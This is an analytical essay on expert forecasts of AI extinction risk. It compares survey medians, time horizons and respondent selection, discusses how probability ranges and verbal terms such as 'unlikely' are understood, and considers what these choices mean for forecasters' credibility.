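The surveys differed in more than their respondents, so they don't show that AI safety specialists are five times as worried as AI researchers in general. The summit question covered disasters from any cause, and one attendee was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The question also covered about 74 years, while the researchers' question covered 100. The summit attendees answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had advanced in that time.

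The table compares these surveys with the answers the Harvard audience gave before Nate Soares's talk and with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Group and year | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
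| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | None | 50% |
| Tournament: general existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 4.75% |
| Tournament: AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament: superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

The tournament isolates the effect of the time horizon because the same people gave probabilities for several dates. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so the last figure is 150 times the first. In the 2023 survey, however, adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Presumably most researchers thought the danger would come within a century, or hardly noticed the limit.

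The definition of the event can matter just as much. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with $100 billion in losses enough to count as one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but they counted only events that killed at least 10% of humanity. The surveys also polled different people, but the definitions probably explain more of the gap.

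The tournament is the clearest example of how the choice of respondents affects the median, because everyone in it considered the same event and date. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' median.

Selection probably explains much of the gap for the summit, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. But the tournament's general existential-risk experts had presumably made a similar career choice, and their median was only 4.75%. There were only 15 of them, and they were forecasting extinction alone, four years before the summit. At least one summit attendee put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a serious possibility. A good part of the 25% may therefore come from the word "disempowerment", which attendees interpreted in several ways. Some did not count a future run by AI as disempowerment if it still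 reflected human values.

AI Impacts did more to avoid a sample of worried people. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents. About 85% of those it contacted still did not take part. Scientific American suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts has since responded by checking the respondents least likely to have joined out of concern, those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the headline figure, but it does not show that 5% is right, and people who have barely considered a question are a questionable authority on it.

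### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Persuasion Tournament gave participants months to improve their forecasts, whereas a survey usually takes each person's first answer. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The figures for AI come from 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 general experts.

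Discussion hardly reduced the gap between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts'. Individual estimates varied far more than these intervals, which indicate only how far each median might have moved with a different sample of similar people. Some superforecasters put the risk at less than one in a million, and some AI experts thought extinction nearly certain.

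The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the questions that had come due. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. A listener who had trusted both groups equally should, on that result alone, have become about 79% confident in the experts' figure.

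Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals may still be wrong about whether it will cause human extinction. Accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so the scores could not show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction risk.

The Institute now runs a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys meant to track what these people believe about AI and why. The panel has the advantage of returning to the same subjects, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from its opening survey a year before. Some of the panel's questions concern large harms that people would survive to see. The Institute's median expert gives roughly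 a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

So far, the panel has underestimated AI progress, as the tournament did. Its median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% accuracy on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the section's problems soon after the survey closed. The Institute cautions that scores on future sets may be lower, because the problems change.

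### What a later reader can check

A journalist in 2050 could not check whether the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were right about extinction, because the question most of them answered has no deadline and the version with a deadline runs until 2123. The journalist also could not ask respondents to explain their estimates, since the survey does not publish their names. This anonymity lets a researcher who answered 80% keep quiet about it if no catastrophe happens during their career, and it leaves a researcher who answered 0% unable to prove that they did.

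Unlike Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" or Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, a survey median is not the responsibility of any one person, even a respondent who also answered 5%. If a survey later seems alarmist or complacent, people will probably blame the organizers or "AI experts" in general, including the many who never answered it. No experiment in the work on floods, eruptions and share prices tested this, but criticism of AI Impacts already shows the pattern. Critics have questioned its response rate, funders and sample, since there was no individual forecaster to question.

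Readers can fairly judge a survey organizer on whether the published figure matches the question that people were asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress.

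These are different quantities. A panelist who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may be just as sure that most will choose another description, and would then give rapid progress almost no chance of being the panel's verdict. The blogger titotal described the same problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected the wording of its report. The panelists had made no mistake, but for a while the public record contained a probability that none of them had given.

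Survey results also depend on the method of analysis. To estimate when AI will reach various milestones, AI Impacts collects a few pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fits a curve to them and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The extinction figures need no curve, so they are easier to check, but someone still has to choose between the median and the mean.

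Answers to short-term survey questions can be checked within a few years. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved one in 2026. This doesn't refute the forecast, which included some chance of it happening that early, but it fits the same pattern of underestimating AI.

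Not every survey has erred that way. AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 of AI test scores, company revenue and public attention, which the organizers later scored. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with both groups, explains that the survey helps to track a particular view of the future, in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge. A survey with checkable questions can therefore build a reputation separate from that of its respondents, but it cannot show that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

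### When the disagreement is visible

A single median doesn't show how far apart experts are, so an audience may take it for a consensus. AI researchers may also overestimate how much they agree. In 2023, their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task varied widely, but only 10% of those asked thought their own view differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

Publishing the spread of estimates can reduce the forecasters' credibility. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared two sources who contradicted each other with two who agreed on an ambiguous message, keeping the overall information equivalent. People judged the contradictory sources less credible, whether the outcome at stake was good or bad. This suggests that reporting the tournament's results as "superforecasters say 0.38% and AI experts say 3%" would damage both groups'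 credibility more than a joint statement that the risk lies somewhere between the two figures. This is an inference, because the studies measured judgments about pairs of sources and did not involve forecasts of extinction.

Listeners also have to work out why experts disagree. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. An audience that accepts this explanation may dismiss the higher estimates as ignorance, even though many came from people who publish at the same conferences.

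Showing the full spread of estimates could help protect the experts' collective credibility after the outcome is known. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, readers who know only that "experts" gave 5% may decide that the whole field raised a false alarm, even though many experts gave 1% or less. But the low estimates can improve someone's standing only if readers know who made them. The tournament reports its results by type of expert, so superforecasters as a group could claim some credit, while the AI researchers who gave the same answers in an anonymous survey could not.

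## Ranges of probability

A speaker may give the probability of an AI catastrophe as a range, such as "10–25%", because experts disagree, because the speaker can't settle on a figure, or because the speaker's figure depends on what companies and governments do. Readers can't tell from the range alone which reason applies.

### Three meanings of "10–25%"

| Meaning | What the speaker might say in full | What could later test it |
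|---|---|---|
| An imprecise probability | "My own estimate is somewhere from 10% to 25%, and I can't narrow it down." | Many forecasts of the same kind |
| A probability that depends on assumptions | "10% if governments require safeguards, 25% if they don't." | Seeing which assumption held, then scoring that figure |
| A spread of opinion | "Among the people I trust, the lowest estimate is 10% and the highest is 25%." | Asking those people |

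In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, a dissertation on how readers judge warnings of terrorist attacks, Dieckmann (2007) gives two reasons for using a range. It can show how much a result depends on the analyst's inputs, or how unsure the analyst is of the probability itself. If the range reflects the analyst's uncertainty, the analyst can narrow it by learning more. If it depends on a choice that governments have yet to make, more study of AI may not narrow it. A range that reflects differing opinions can narrow just because people have persuaded one another.

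Audiences may also react differently to each meaning. *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats* (McDowell and Kause, 2021) cites two recent reviews, which found that admitting uncertainty does little harm overall but that reactions tend to be worse when estimates conflict. A speaker who gives a range because they are unsure could therefore lose some credibility if listeners think the range reflects disagreement among experts. The risk is probably small, since the paper's own experiment found no harm from either imprecise or conflicting estimates.

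### What Amodei and Hinton meant

In September 2026 Axios wrote that Dario Amodei "has estimated a 10%-25% chance of a catastrophic outcome". The range dates from October 2023, when Amodei said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that his chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization might be "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". The range covered both the danger from AI models themselves and the danger of people misusing them. He called it his own chance and named no assumption that would raise or lower it, which supports reading the range as an imprecise personal probability.

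When Amodei gave his range of 10–25% on the podcast in 2023, 25% was already the top figure. He had told Fortune "maybe 10% or 20%" a few months earlier, and in 2025 he told Axios 25%, a figure that Axios said he had given before. Someone who knew only those two interviews might suppose that "10–25%" was a journalist's summary of his statements, or that his fears had grown since 2023.

Geoffrey Hinton has given a range of 10–20%, but in a 2024 video he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50% and did not say so because other people thought it was lower. He described 10–20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". In remarks that TechSpot quotes, he said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on the same range, and again called it a wild guess.

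Hinton's range comes closest to a spread of opinion, but it is still his own estimate, which he seems to have moved towards those of people he knows. They presumably include some who put the risk near zero and others who think disaster almost certain. If his private figure was 50% and the others averaged 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, giving his own view a ninth of the weight would produce 10%, and giving it a third would produce 20%.

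Listeners who don't know that Hinton's range already takes other experts' views into account may count those views twice. Suppose a listener wants to give Hinton and his colleagues equal weight, and averages 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, with the colleagues' 5% to get 10%. Averaging Hinton's private estimate of 50% with their 5% would give 27.5%.

The compromise also changes how much credibility Hinton should lose if nothing happens. Suppose a listener initially finds a source and a rival who says 0.1% equally credible. If nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the source should fall from 50% to 46% if the source said 15%, and to 33% if the source said 50%. But an audience that learns of Hinton's higher figure may feel that he withheld his real opinion, which could damage their trust in his openness even if they still trust his expertise. Hinton disclosed the higher figure himself,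 but reports of the 10–20% usually leave it out. The Conversation, for example, gives the range as his estimate of the chance of extinction within three decades.

### Why a wider range is no safer

Widening a date range makes it more likely to prove right, but widening a probability range for a single event does not. An estimate of "1–50%" for a catastrophe fits the outcome no better than "10–25%" does, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

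A wider range would help someone who made many such forecasts. If a forecaster gives 10–25% for each of 200 separate events, between 20 and 50 of them should happen. If the forecaster gives 1–50% instead, any number from 2 to 100 would fit, so the forecaster would be very hard to prove wrong. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody will make 200 of them and see how they turn out.

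A Brier score can't settle how accurate a range was either, because it is calculated from a single probability. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10–25% scores between 0.01 and 0.06. A forecast of 1–50% scores between 0.0001, which is almost perfect, and 0.25, which is no better than tossing a coin. The forecaster can therefore claim the better score while a critic insists on the worse one.

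McDowell and Kause report that in some studies people who saw a range focused on its highest or lowest value, while in another they used the middle. In one study, about half of the participants treated every value as equally likely. The listener comparing the source with a rival estimate of 0.1% should have 47% confidence in the source after a quiet decade if they remember "10–25%" as 10%, and 43% if they remember it as 25%. A wider range makes the forecaster's reputation depend more on which value people remember. For "1–50%", confidence could end up anywhere between 50% and 33%.

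The wider a speaker's range, the more their estimate should shift when evidence comes in. Suppose a speaker thinks every value in the range is equally likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same in each decade. For a range of 10–25%, the average is 17.5%, and a decade without a catastrophe should lower it only to 17.3%. For 1–50%, the average should fall from 25.5% to 22.8%. If a speaker who gave the wider range hasn't changed their estimate after ten years, people can reasonably ask why.

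### Terrorism forecasts after an attack

Audiences might judge a forecaster less harshly for using a range, even though its width gives no logical protection. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic as evidence for this. After an unlikely terrorist attack, people blamed a forecaster less and found them more credible if they had given a range rather than a single percentage.

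Dieckmann's dissertation describes one such experiment, in which 81 participants, mostly students at the University of Oregon, read about attacks that had already happened, such as a bomb on a passenger ship in New York that killed more than 900 people. They then read the intelligence report that decision-makers had received three weeks before each attack. Each participant saw four reports. One contained only a narrative of the evidence, and the others added a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%.

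Three groups of 27 participants read reports that expressed the probability in different ways. One group read that "the probability" of an attack was, for example, 5%. Another read that the analysts were 5% "sure". The last group read a best estimate with a low and a high figure, such as 5% with a low of 1% and a high of 10%. Everyone rated the analysts on scales from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | "The probability is" | "We are … sure" | Best estimate with a range |
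|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, reports with a probability | 5.05 | 4.78 | 4.14 |
| Blame, report with narrative only | 5.19 | 4.17 | 4.67 |
| Credibility, reports with a probability | 5.23 | 5.77 | 6.55 |
| Credibility, report with narrative only | 5.58 | 5.68 | 6.85 |

The range group blamed the analysts less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The evidence for a difference in credibility looks much stronger (p = 0.001).

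The narrative-only reports cast doubt on the credibility result, though. They contained no probabilities, yet the range group still rated their authors more than a point higher than the other groups did, a gap at least as large as the one for reports that did contain a range. Perhaps these 27 people were generous raters, or perhaps the ranges in the other reports had improved their opinion of the analysts in general. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that putting a range in a report makes its author more credible. The blame result doesn't have this problem, because the blame the range group assigned for narrative-only reports was almost exactly the average of what the other two groups assigned.

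People blamed analysts less when the stated probability was higher, so Dieckmann checked whether the higher numbers in a range could explain the reduced blame. Average blame was 3.70 for a best estimate of 5% with a high figure of 10%, compared with 4.85 or 4.41, depending on the wording, for 10% alone. The higher numbers therefore do not fully explain the reduced blame. Dieckmann suggests that single figures look more precise and so seem more wrong when the attack happens.

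The range had no such advantage in a companion experiment, in which participants read the same kinds of report without knowing whether an attack would follow. The range group's average credibility rating was 4.94, compared with 5.30 and 5.09 for the other groups. In another of the dissertation's experiments, a range did make the forecaster seem more knowledgeable and trustworthy when the stated probability was 20%, but not when it was 5%.

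### Why the flood and fire experiments found no difference

In experiments on floods and forest fires, Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference between a single figure and a range, whether the range was 10–30% or 15–25%. This hardly conflicts with Dieckmann's terrorism result, where the gap in blame was about 0.3 standard deviations. The Jenkins experiment that compared three numerical formats could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, and it measured credibility, not blame.

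The credibility results conflict, because Dieckmann found a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, which the larger experiments should usually have detected. The most likely explanation is that the teams measured credibility differently. Dieckmann asked for ratings only after the outcome, while Jenkins and colleagues asked before and after it and compared the change, so a group of generous raters would not have affected their result.

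The ranges also differed. Dieckmann's analysts gave a best estimate as well as the two ends, so readers had a specific number and could see that the analyst recognized its uncertainty. The geologists in the flood and fire stories gave only the two ends. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that readers may turn such a range into a single figure, treating "10–30%" as "20%". They also suggest that the benefits and drawbacks of a range may cancel out, because it suits an uncertain hazard but can lead people to question the forecaster's competence.

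No published comparison of these formats shows which explanation is right, but an inexpensive experiment could test them. Researchers could give people "20%", "10–30%" or "20%, and between 10% and 30%", and measure blame and credibility before and after the event.

In all of these experiments the unlikely event happened. After an attack, a high upper figure shows that the analyst saw the danger, but the upper figure in "10–25%" would more likely look like exaggeration after a decade without an AI catastrophe. Giving a range might then no longer reduce blame, or might even increase it, though none of these studies tested this.

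### How much precision an audience wants

For quantities such as distances and dates, a wider interval is more likely to be right but tells people less. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described this in 1995 as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, an audience's dissatisfaction with an interval is |t − m|/g + α ln g, where t is the true value, m is the middle of the interval, g is its width and α is the weight the audience puts on informativeness.

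Suppose one geologist forecasts that a flood will reach 10–30 km, another forecasts 18–20 km, and it reaches 22 km. With α set at 1, the wide forecast scores 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.1 and the narrow one scores 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. Lower scores are better, so the narrow forecast rates better even though it was wrong. Jenkins and colleagues cite later studies consistent with this, in which people trusted narrow forecasts more despite their smaller chance of containing the outcome.

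Widening a probability range for a single event brings only the downside of this trade-off, which is that the range becomes less informative. The reason to widen it is to be honest about how little the speaker knows.

Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle, also from 1995, generalizes that reason by holding that a statement should be as precise as its subject allows. A single figure would suit a roulette wheel, while a range or a word would suit an event that nobody can forecast closely. Jenkins and colleagues tested whether audiences apply this principle. They expected the narrow range to do better for the flood, the more predictable hazard, and the wide range to do better for the fire, but they found no such pattern.

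The principle also depends on knowing how much precision a subject allows, which people often underestimate. Friedman et al. studied a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that rounding forecasters' probabilities into a few broad categories made them less accurate. The detail was therefore useful, contrary to the critics they describe, who think that numerical probabilities in foreign policy give "arbitrary detail instead of useful insight". The researchers could check the answers to the tournament's questions, but no one can show whether the difference between a 10% and a 15% chance of extinction by AI carries any information.

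In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons tested a version of the worry that giving a range makes speakers look unsure of themselves. Across 11 studies, about 4,800 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They didn't mind advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, though they thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". When they had to choose, they tended to prefer uncertain advice to certain advice.

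Those ranges covered outcomes, not probabilities, so the finding applies only indirectly to "10–25%". It suggests that a speaker who gives such a range confidently should lose little credibility at the time. Hinton's "wild guess" sounds more like "not sure", and may hurt his credibility more than the width of his range does.

### Acting on a range

Jenkins and colleagues note that a decision-maker must eventually choose one action or another, however imprecise the estimate. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and a government can buy a safeguard that is certain to prevent it. On average, buying it saves money if it costs less than the probability of the disaster times $100 billion. If the estimated probability is 10–25%, the safeguard is worth $10–25 billion, and if it is 1–50%, the safeguard is worth $1–50 billion.

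| Price of the safeguard | If the risk is 10–25% | If the risk is 1–50% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Buy | Buy |
| $5 billion | Buy | Unclear |
| $15 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| $30 billion | Don't buy | Unclear |
| $60 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The width of the range affects the decision only if the price is $1–10 billion or $25–50 billion. At those prices, the narrow range is enough to decide, but the wide one isn't. When a range isn't enough to decide, the government needs a way to reduce it to one number.

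If the government uses the midpoint of each range, 10–25% becomes 17.5% and 1–50% becomes 25.5%. At a price of $20 billion, it would buy on the advice of the expert with the wide range but not the other, even though the expert with the wide range claims to know less. Because 1% and 50% differ by a factor of 50, a government might prefer the geometric mean, which is about 7% for the wide range and 16% for the narrow one. The expert with the wide range then seems less worried than the other. A cautious government might use the top of each range and buy at any price below $25 billion on the narrow range or $50 billion on the wide one.

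The range "1–50%" doesn't show which method the expert would endorse. Adding a best estimate, as Dieckmann's analysts did, would make this clear. If the expert said "Probably about 10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%", the government would know both what to do at $20 billion and how unsure the expert is.

That second piece of information affects how much to spend on further research. Suppose that every value in the range is equally likely, and that research could establish the true probability before the government has to decide. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the research would be worth up to about $3.7 billion for a range of 1–50%, but only about $0.8 billion for a range of 10–25%.

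Extinction would be so great a loss that even a 1% risk would justify most safeguards, so both ranges would usually lead to the same decision. The low end of a range matters much more than the high end, because a 0.001% risk could justify far fewer safeguards than a 1% risk.

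## Verbal terms and warnings without a probability

A word such as "unlikely" covers a range of probabilities, as "10–25%" does, but listeners have to guess where the range begins and ends. In *Words of estimative probability*, Jason Collins retells an example from March 1951, when the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures from 20% to 80%.

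These were professionals discussing a phrase from their own organization. The public has less context for interpreting what Paul Christiano means by a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI.

### How people read "unlikely"

In the second share-price experiment by Collins and Mandel, the people who translated "unlikely" into a percentage put it at 48% on average, with a standard deviation of 27 points. If their answers followed a bell curve, about a third were below 21% or above 75%. "Likely" averaged 63%, only 15 points higher than "unlikely".

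Misunderstandings may have inflated the 48%. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, in *Combining verbal forecasts*, asked people what "rather unlikely" meant without mentioning shares, and the average answer was 27%. But the standard deviation was still 18.5 points, so one listener could take the phrase to mean 8% and another 45% without either being unusual. Suppose both hear a speaker call a catastrophe in the next decade "rather unlikely" and a rival put the chance at 0.1%, and both start out equally confident in the two forecasters. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the first listener should have 48% confidence in the speaker and the second only 36%.

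Verbal terms are also imprecise at the low end of the scale, where many AI risk estimates lie. A speaker could describe both 1% and 0.001% as "very low", though the two would justify very different safeguards.

### The extremity effect

People also use "unlikely" for things that have never happened, as they did when they completed sentences about floodwater. Psychologists call this the *extremity effect*. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) gives a similar example about laptop batteries. When a chart shows that batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, people tend to use "unlikely" for a battery life longer than 3.5 hours.

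The same people would usually translate "unlikely" as between 10% and 40%. A speaker may therefore say "unlikely" about an outcome with a frequency of zero, and a listener who can't see the chart may take this to mean a one-in-four chance. "Possible" causes a similar misunderstanding. In a study of sea levels, participants called a rise of 45 cm "possible" when it made up 10% of the outcomes on their chart, and later gave the same rise a 50% chance.

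Juanchich and colleagues tested one explanation, that people silently add "at least" to a prediction, so that "unlikely to last four hours" means unlikely to last four hours or more. Only a minority read predictions that way. The effect also depends on the term used. When 114 people wrote predictions in their own terms, only 15% of the usable statements named an extreme value. Most people predicted the most common outcome, though they still overestimated how common it was.

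Human extinction is outside the range of recorded outcomes, as a four-hour battery life was in the experiment. An expert who calls it "unlikely" may think it practically impossible, while a listener who translates the word as 27% will think the expert is very worried. An expert who privately thinks the risk is 20% could just as easily say "unlikely" and reassure a listener who reserves that word for things that never happen. However, the experiments used quantities with a known distribution, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't, so the effect may not carry over.

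### The climate panel's scale

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing what its terms mean. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The scale has seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%).

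In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested an earlier version on 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Participants read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability the writers had in mind. Some had no guide to the terms, some could click a button to open the IPCC's table, and others saw a percentage range beside the term in every sentence.

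| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no percentage in the sentence | Median reading, percentages beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When sentences gave no percentages, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Half of the sentences with negative terms contained a double negative, which might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

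Letting readers open the table helped only slightly. Printing the numerical range beside the verbal term helped more, and cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%.

Later surveys found the same problem in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC does, and only 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

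Budescu attributes part of the problem to the IPCC's scale, whose limits for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than the ranges people have in mind when they use those words. He and his colleagues drew up new limits from American participants' everyday use of the terms and checked them against British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He also recommends always printing a range next to the term and letting writers narrow it when the evidence allows.

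Readers tend to interpret verbal terms as closer to 50% than the writer intended, including when a writer describes an AI catastrophe as "very unlikely". If readers take a risk of under 10% to be 17% or 33%, the writer will seem more worried than they are, and a decade without a catastrophe will damage their credibility more than it should.

Adding a verbal term to a numerical probability seems not to improve readers' understanding. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used a term from NATO's scale, the matching percentages, or both. Readers came closer to the official meaning with percentages than with the term alone, and using both worked no better than percentages alone. In an earlier study that Mandel and Irwin describe,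 people overestimated the side effects of a cancer treatment far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the figure. The volcano experiment suggests that adding a term can also reduce credibility, since the forecaster lost more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone.

A published scale also lets people check a forecaster's calibration, but only over many forecasts, so a company that issues only a few forecasts about AI catastrophe would gain little from this.

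Even with an agreed scale, two statements with the same percentage may have been derived in different ways. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method of scoring that compatibility. Climate scientists at least have such methods, but a company that adopted the scale for AI catastrophe would still have to explain where its percentages came from.

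### When several experts say the same thing

If two advisers each give a 60% chance that a share price will rise, most listeners conclude that the chance is about 60%, but if both say that a rise is "likely", some conclude that it is "very likely". Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found this pattern in eight studies with 7,334 people and describe listeners as averaging numbers but "counting" words.

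Only a minority of listeners gave a more extreme forecast than the advisers had. In one of the studies, two advisers said that a rise was "rather likely", which was 7 on a ten-point scale. Chicago Booth reports that just over 29% of participants who saw these words gave a forecast of 8 or more, compared with roughly 10% of those who saw numbers.

Teigen and colleagues suspected that the direction of the phrase mattered more than the probability it expressed. They asked 597 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, the chance of a price rise, first after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst repeated it.

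| What both analysts said about a rise | Average rating after one | Average rating after both |
|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| "A chance" | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| "Not completely certain" | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| "30–40%" | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| "60–70%" | 6.7 | 7.2 |

Participants translated "a chance" as 42% and "not completely certain" as 52%. But hearing "a chance" twice made a rise seem more likely, while hearing "not completely certain" twice made it seem less likely. Repeated numbers also raised the ratings, though by less than repeated positive words did. Mislavsky and Gaertig had found very little change with numbers, so the difference between words and numbers may be smaller than their title suggests.

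In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, Samuel Marks and Christiano all warned about AI in phrases such as "could" and "meaningful risk". If listeners combine these phrases as participants in the experiments combined "a chance", they will be more worried than any one of the warnings would have made them. If a decade then passes without serious harm from AI, all three could lose credibility for a stronger claim than any of them made. The experiments used two strangers discussing shares, so applying them to AI warnings is only an analogy. Extra warnings would also add worry only up to a point, since ACSH's *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?* reports that the effect grew up to about five advisers and then levelled off.

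It can be reasonable to become more worried after a second warning. Suppose two experts each start with a 1% estimate of the risk, then find evidence that raises it to 10%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knows about both findings should put the risk at 55%. (The odds begin at 1 to 99, and each finding multiplies them by 11.) If both experts relied on the same paper, the estimate should stay at 10%.

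People can take shared evidence into account when the overlap is obvious. In Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, participants judged a tennis doubles team with the help of two scouts. They moved further towards certainty when each scout had watched a different player than when both had watched the whole team, and verbal forecasts moved them further than numerical ones. AI experts rarely explain how much of their evidence they share. Many read the same research, and Geoffrey Hinton explicitly draws on the opinions of people he knows for his 10–20% estimate, so listeners should probably count several such warnings as little more than one.

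Verbal terms can also hide disagreement. In another study by Teigen and colleagues, participants tended to think that two analysts agreed when one said "a chance" and the other "rather likely", but that they disagreed when one said "30–40%" and the other "60–70%". By the same logic, two experts who both call AI extinction "a real risk" will seem to agree even if one means 0.4% and the other 40%.

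### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. They stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence contains no probability or date, which helped people with very different views to sign it, from Altman (">0%") to Amodei (25%). Some of them would probably not have signed a statement that put the risk at 10%.

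No outcome could refute the sentence, because it is a recommendation. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the signatories can say that governments listened or that the danger still lies ahead. Other evidence could count against it, such as research showing that advanced AI is easy to control, or governments finding that the proposed safeguards cause more harm than they prevent.

Audiences may still judge the signatories on whether their advice seems to have been worthwhile. If governments spend heavily on AI safety and nothing goes wrong, some people will call the spending a waste and blame those who asked for it. Because the signatories gave no probability, such as 10%, they will be unable to cite one as evidence that they had always thought a catastrophe unlikely. But they also gave no deadline, so there will be no particular date when critics can declare them wrong.

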